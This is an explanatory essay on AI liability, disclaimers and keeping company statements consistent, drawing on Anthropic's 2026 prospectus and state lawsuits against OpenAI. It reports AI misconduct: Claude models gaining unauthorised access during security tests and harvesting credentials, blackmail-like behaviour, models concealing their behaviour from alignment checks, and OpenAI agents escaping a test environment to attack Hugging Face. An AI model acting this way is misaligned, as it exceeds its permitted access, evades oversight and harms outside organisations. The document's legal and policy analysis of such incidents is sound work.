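The best argument for disclaimers is that users often know more than the seller about what is at stake. A company selling a general assistant can't tell whether a customer wants a summary for a pub quiz or for a merger. Suppose the assistant costs $240 a year, and each year one customer in a thousand loses $500,000 by acting on a wrong answer. To cover those losses, the company would have to add $500 to every customer's annual bill. People who use it only to tidy up emails would pay for the few who made large decisions without checking the answer. The company could instead refuse all questions about law, money and health, but that would hurt careful users as well.

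This argument is strongest when a business negotiates the terms, has its own experts, and can buy insurance. It is also reasonable when a user can check an answer in seconds and a mistake does little harm.

The objection to disclaimers is that they move risk to people who don't know they have accepted it. A study of online software shops by Yannis Bakos and two colleagues found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Even people who read the terms rarely learn how often the system is wrong, which they need to know to decide whether the risk is worth taking. The company can measure and reduce the error rate, but has less reason to if customers bear the losses from its mistakes. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) quotes an essay in which the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that businesses should answer for an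 AI agent's errors as they would for an employee's, and not "hide behind the excuse of faulty AI".

A fairer rule would make each side responsible for the risks it can control. If a customer tells an AI agent to book a hotel in the wrong city, the customer should pay. If the customer names the right city and the agent books another, the company is in a better position to prevent the mistake, and making the customer "solely responsible" is hard to defend. If a company advertises that its product will save customers the trouble of checking, it should also bear more of the cost when they believe the advertisement, because it encouraged the reliance that its disclaimer forbids.

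## Keeping statements to customers, investors and regulators consistent

The promise and the disclaimer for Copilot were on two public pages that anyone could open. Contradictions between statements to different audiences are harder to notice, because few people other than government lawyers read both a company's securities filings and its advice for parents. In 2026 ten American states sued OpenAI, and their case relied partly on comparing its assurances with what it had said elsewhere about danger.

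### Why companies warn investors about everything

A company's risk factors have to cover its material risks. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts look at both the likelihood and the size of the harm, so a remote danger can be material if it is big enough. If the company leaves out a material fact that it should have included, buyers can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

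Anthropic (2026) began presenting its share sale to investors on 10 November, proposing to sell 825 million shares, including some from existing owners, at $70 to $78 each. If the shares sold at $74 and then fell by a tenth because of a danger the prospectus had left out, buyers would lose about $6.1 billion and could sue to recover it. A lawyer can add a warning in a few hours, and hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share sales, discourages generic warnings and requires a short summary when the risk factors run to more than fifteen pages, but neither rule does much to change the incentive to add more warnings.

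A long list of risk factors doesn't protect a company that presents past events as future possibilities. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. It had known since 2015 that an outside developer had passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, to settle the SEC's charge that it had called the risk hypothetical for more than two years after learning this. Investors also sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court in California let their suit continue. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without deciding it. Some other courts are more lenient, reasoning that readers take risk factors as warnings about the future and not as reports on the past.

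A company shouldn't depend on finding a lenient court. Somebody should check each "could" or "may" in a draft to see whether the event has already happened. If it has, the company should say so and give the date and scale.

Exaggerating what AI does can also be securities fraud. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with deceiving investors. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed users' purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contract workers placed the orders by hand. Each of the two criminal charges carries up to twenty years in prison, a much more severe penalty than the payments in most of the FTC's cases. The alleged lie also mattered more to investors than to customers, because a shopper who received the right item lost little if a person had placed the order,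 while investors were paying for a business that could grow without hiring more people to do that work.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives the total length as 335 pages. Mills reports that the risk factors contain 69,800 words, which would take more than four and a half hours to read. Those in Meta's 2012 filing, made when the company was still called Facebook, contained 15,600 words. But those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, contained 50,400, so Anthropic is less unusual than the comparison with Meta suggests. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

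A rough test for boilerplate is whether a warning would still make sense if the company's name were replaced with that of a bank or a shoe manufacturer. The warning that buying the shares "involves a high degree of risk" would, as would many of the warnings about competition, regulation and the economy. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, found much of it repetitive.

Anthropic's computing bills are a risk specific to the company and may be the most likely way for an investor to lose money soon. It has promised to pay for huge amounts of computing, sometimes even if it doesn't need the capacity, while its customers can reduce their use fairly quickly. In October, Mills put these commitments at $750 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $895.4 billion, from an amended filing a week later. That is about thirteen years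 of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter.

Other specific warnings concern the models themselves:

- Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model that misbehaved could undermine the work meant to control it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes a warning that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their behaviour.
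- The most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).
- After a catastrophe, the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover the harm.
- Anthropic is in a dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow every lawful use of its models. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns that the fight could damage its reputation however it ends.

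The prospectus also discloses that four Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic adds that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also acknowledges that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail. It says its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic avoids Facebook's mistake here by covering both the past and the future, but an investor can't learn from this wording alone how often the safeguards failed or how badly.

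Anthropic is vaguer about extinction. Its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Readers can't tell from this whether management shares the concerns. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down its willingness to pay for safety.

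An investor would probably struggle to win a lawsuit over this difference, because Amodei's estimate is an opinion and is already public. Warnings of this kind also have little precedent. Before the filing, the website The State of AI called a warning about human extinction "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error", since securities law assumes that the worst outcome is financial. It predicted that lawyers would describe the danger as reputational harm, regulation and liability. Anthropic did this in part, but also named the danger itself. A more consistent warning would have included Amodei's estimate and mentioned any disagreement within the company.

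The same document presents AI's power as a reason to invest. Anthropic's opening lists AI among "the most consequential technologies in human history" and promises faster science, cures and economic growth "if managed well". That condition makes careful management part of the case for investing. Anthropic's cover page says that the company's purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and that a trust with no financial interest in the company generally has the power to choose a majority of its directors. Investors may therefore prefer Anthropic because of a danger that would put them off another company.

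A technology can be both dangerous and valuable, so this isn't a contradiction. But investors also need to know that caution may cost them money. Anthropic states on the prospectus cover that it must balance their financial interests against other people's, and concedes in the risk factors that its need for the best models could conflict with safety. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, the company announced the six-week training delay on its own. If his reading was right, Anthropic had either changed its policy or described it badly, and prospective investors would want to know which.

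Companies can correct a prospectus while the sale is pending. Rijo reports that the early November version contained new text on AI safety, and Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. Anyone who quotes the October version should check whether the quoted sentence is still in the later versions.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. This is more a criticism of securities law than of Anthropic, since a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares. System cards already serve part of that purpose, but a member of the public who finds a serious omission in one usually can't sue over it, as a shareholder could over an omission in a prospectus.

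### What the states say OpenAI promised

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, naming five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. The state alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by marketing ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable. It cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The state also objects to advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, to posts that encourage people to use it for their health care, and to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It says the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

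The state contrasts these claims with research, press reports and other people's lawsuits. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged several people to kill themselves and helped others plan violence, and that OpenAI released it knowing it was dangerous. Some of the evidence is weaker than the state suggests. The finding that 45% of answers about world events contained errors covers several chatbots, not just ChatGPT. In a medical study the state cites, people who used AI made as many wrong diagnoses as people who relied on themselves. That undermines an advertisement promising help, but it doesn't show that the AI made anyone worse off.

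Safety claims aimed at parents may be easier to test than a claim that safety is core to a company's mission, because a court can compare them with how the product works. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, that the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 work only if the child's account is linked to a parent's, and that even then parents receive alerts only in limited situations.

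PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims in the lawsuit, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state wants damages, the surrender of profits, a court order changing OpenAI's conduct, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted 10,000 misled parents as separate violations, the penalties alone could reach $100 million. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent.

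Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Their main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states allege that OpenAI built a façade out of its non-profit status, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and a pledge to devote more of its computing to safety research, which they say it did not keep. They contrast these with warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders, and with OpenAI's own admissions after its models attacked Hugging Face. Iowa also makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

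The computing pledge may be the most useful of these statements for the states, because records should show how much computing power safety researchers received. A parent can learn very little from a non-profit structure about whether a chatbot suits a 13-year-old. Counting Florida's case, nine state courts may now consider many of the same sentences, and they could reach different conclusions.

California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The case mainly concerns what OpenAI does before it releases a model. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments, under strict control and with constant oversight. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment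 and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and says it did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That would be hard to reconcile with a promise of strict control, but its seriousness depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and what the agents did in each incident. The state says OpenAI has refused to give it details of all the incidents. California's complaint seeks civil penalties and an order to end the danger. Under the state's unfair competition law, the penalty is up to $2,500 per violation.

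### Do warnings prove that a company knew?

California argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also objects that press reports and OpenAI's own statements since the attack have evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue machines. The state considers the attack an ordinary failure, in which a company tested something it knew to be dangerous in a place that could not contain it. A company's talk of danger can thus be used against it as evidence of what it knew, but may also help it by making a preventable accident seem mysterious.

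Florida uses the same idea less convincingly. It quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence might wipe out humanity because it "doesn't care about us much either way". His fear of a technology that did not yet exist doesn't show that he knew in 2025 that ChatGPT would give a teenager dangerous advice. To prove that, the state needs test results, user complaints and internal messages about the product.

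What a company knew affects both fault and the size of the penalty. Florida's penalties apply to wilful violations, and according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A specific warning makes it hard for a company to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. But it doesn't prove that the company took too little care, as a Georgia court recognised when it ruled for OpenAI in Mark Walters' defamation case. A warning weakens a company's defence most when the company has also given an assurance about the same risk. For example, a company that says its models may break out of a test, but also promises that its tests are secure, will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to check their security.

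OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on Florida's suit, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). It could argue that "core to our mission" is puffery or an honest opinion, that its parental controls are real, and that it warns users under the chat box and in its terms that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Those warnings would do little to correct an advertisement, for the same reasons as with Copilot, but they could help OpenAI against a user who saw and ignored them. OpenAI could also argue that it didn't cause its users' later actions. The states have yet to prove their allegations.

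### A consistency check

A company can look for such contradictions before a state's lawyers do. The simplest method is a table with a row for each risk and a column for each audience. An invented company that sells an AI agent for managing email and travel might fill it in like this:

| Risk | Customers and public | Investors | Regulators | Statement to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bookings | "Gets it right every time" | Errors could cost us customers | 3% of test bookings were wrong | The advertisement, and the filing if it omits known errors |
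| Escape during tests | "We test in a sealed environment" | An agent could reach outside systems | Two agents did so in May | The web page and the filing |
| Use by children | "For adults only" | Schoolchildren are our fastest-growing group | A fifth of users seem to be under 18 | "For adults only", unless the company starts checking ages |
| Help with cyberattacks | "It could shut down a power grid" | Misuse could cause serious harm | It found only minor flaws in old software | The claim about the power grid |

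The staff who fill in the table should start from test results and incident records rather than from what the company has already published, because three departments may have copied the same mistake. In the second row, only the regulators have a complete account. The web page is false, and the filing describes something that happened in May as only a possibility. In the last row, the alarming statement is the false one, and the company should withdraw it even if it helps the chief executive argue for a treaty.

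Customers, investors and regulators don't all need the same wording or level of detail. A regulator may need the exact method of an attack, but publishing it would help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptographic discovery is an example. The person checking should be concerned if the company gives these audiences different facts or probabilities, or tells one that something "could" happen and another that it "did".

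Some statements that seem to conflict can both be true. Anthropic has claimed the "strongest safeguards", while its prospectus describes its safeguards as incomplete, but the strongest safeguards in an industry may still have gaps. A company can test such a pair by showing each statement to the other audience and asking whether it would feel misled. A bank that chose Claude because of its safeguards would probably want to know about the gaps, and Anthropic could add them to the sales page in one sentence.

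Each entry in the table should include a date, a model version and the person responsible. The company should review the table before a launch, before a securities filing and after any serious incident. The reviewer needs the authority to stop an advertisement, or marketing staff will treat the findings as suggestions. The terms of use will be the easiest document to change, but, as with Copilot, changing them won't correct a false commercial. The company should keep copies of whatever it withdraws, because destroying records when a lawsuit is likely can do it more harm than the original statement.

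### Does this liability teach companies to say less?

California could quote nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings because OpenAI had published them. A company that had never mentioned cyberattacks would have given the state less to use. Suppose a company's chief lawyer thinks a frank article about a model's dangers would raise the chance of losing a $1 billion case from 20% to 22%. By that estimate, publishing the article would add $20 million to the company's expected loss, which gives the lawyer a reason to advise against it. The lawyer has a similar reason to discourage frank internal emails, and even tests that might produce alarming results.

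One reply is that the states are mainly challenging assurances. If OpenAI had warned of cyberattacks and made no promises about oversight, California would have had a weaker case for deception, though it could still have sued over the attack itself. A company can remove the contradiction by dropping either the warning or the assurance. Unfortunately, it may well keep the assurance, because that reassures parents and business customers, and nobody has shown that warnings attract many of either.

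The law limits how much a company gains by keeping quiet about risks. Investors can sue over omissions, so a company that sells shares has to disclose serious dangers in a public filing. The "should have known" standard also covers some deliberate ignorance, although it is hard to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it. Outsiders depend heavily on voluntary statements by companies that aren't selling shares, such as research papers about a model that isn't yet on sale, and legal protection is weakest for these statements.

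There is little direct evidence that lawsuits have silenced AI companies. Anthropic filed its 93 pages of risk factors less than two weeks after the eight states sued OpenAI, though securities law gave it strong reasons to do so. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with published information, blog posts and redacted messages. Such a response could reflect either fear of having its words used in court or an attempt to hide something.

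Other fields have rules that protect some kinds of candour. American federal courts don't let an injured person prove negligence by showing that the company made its product safer after the accident, because allowing that evidence would discourage repairs. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and keeps those reports out of public records requests. It also exempts good-faith statements, but only from legal claims brought under SB 53 itself.

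Legislators could borrow from these rules. They could reduce the penalty when a company reports an incident quickly and in full, before anyone else discovers it. They could also bar courts from treating a general warning as sufficient proof of negligence, while still letting a state use it to show that a contradictory assurance was false. Excluding warnings from evidence entirely would go too far, because a judge can't assess a promise of secure testing without knowing what the company believed about its models.

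Any such protection should apply only to detailed disclosures. A statement like "AI may cause catastrophic harm" is easy to publish, and if it earned a lower penalty, companies would add it to every document. To qualify, a company should have to state which model was involved, what the model did, when the company found out, and what it has changed since. It should also have to correct any earlier assurance that the incident showed to be false.
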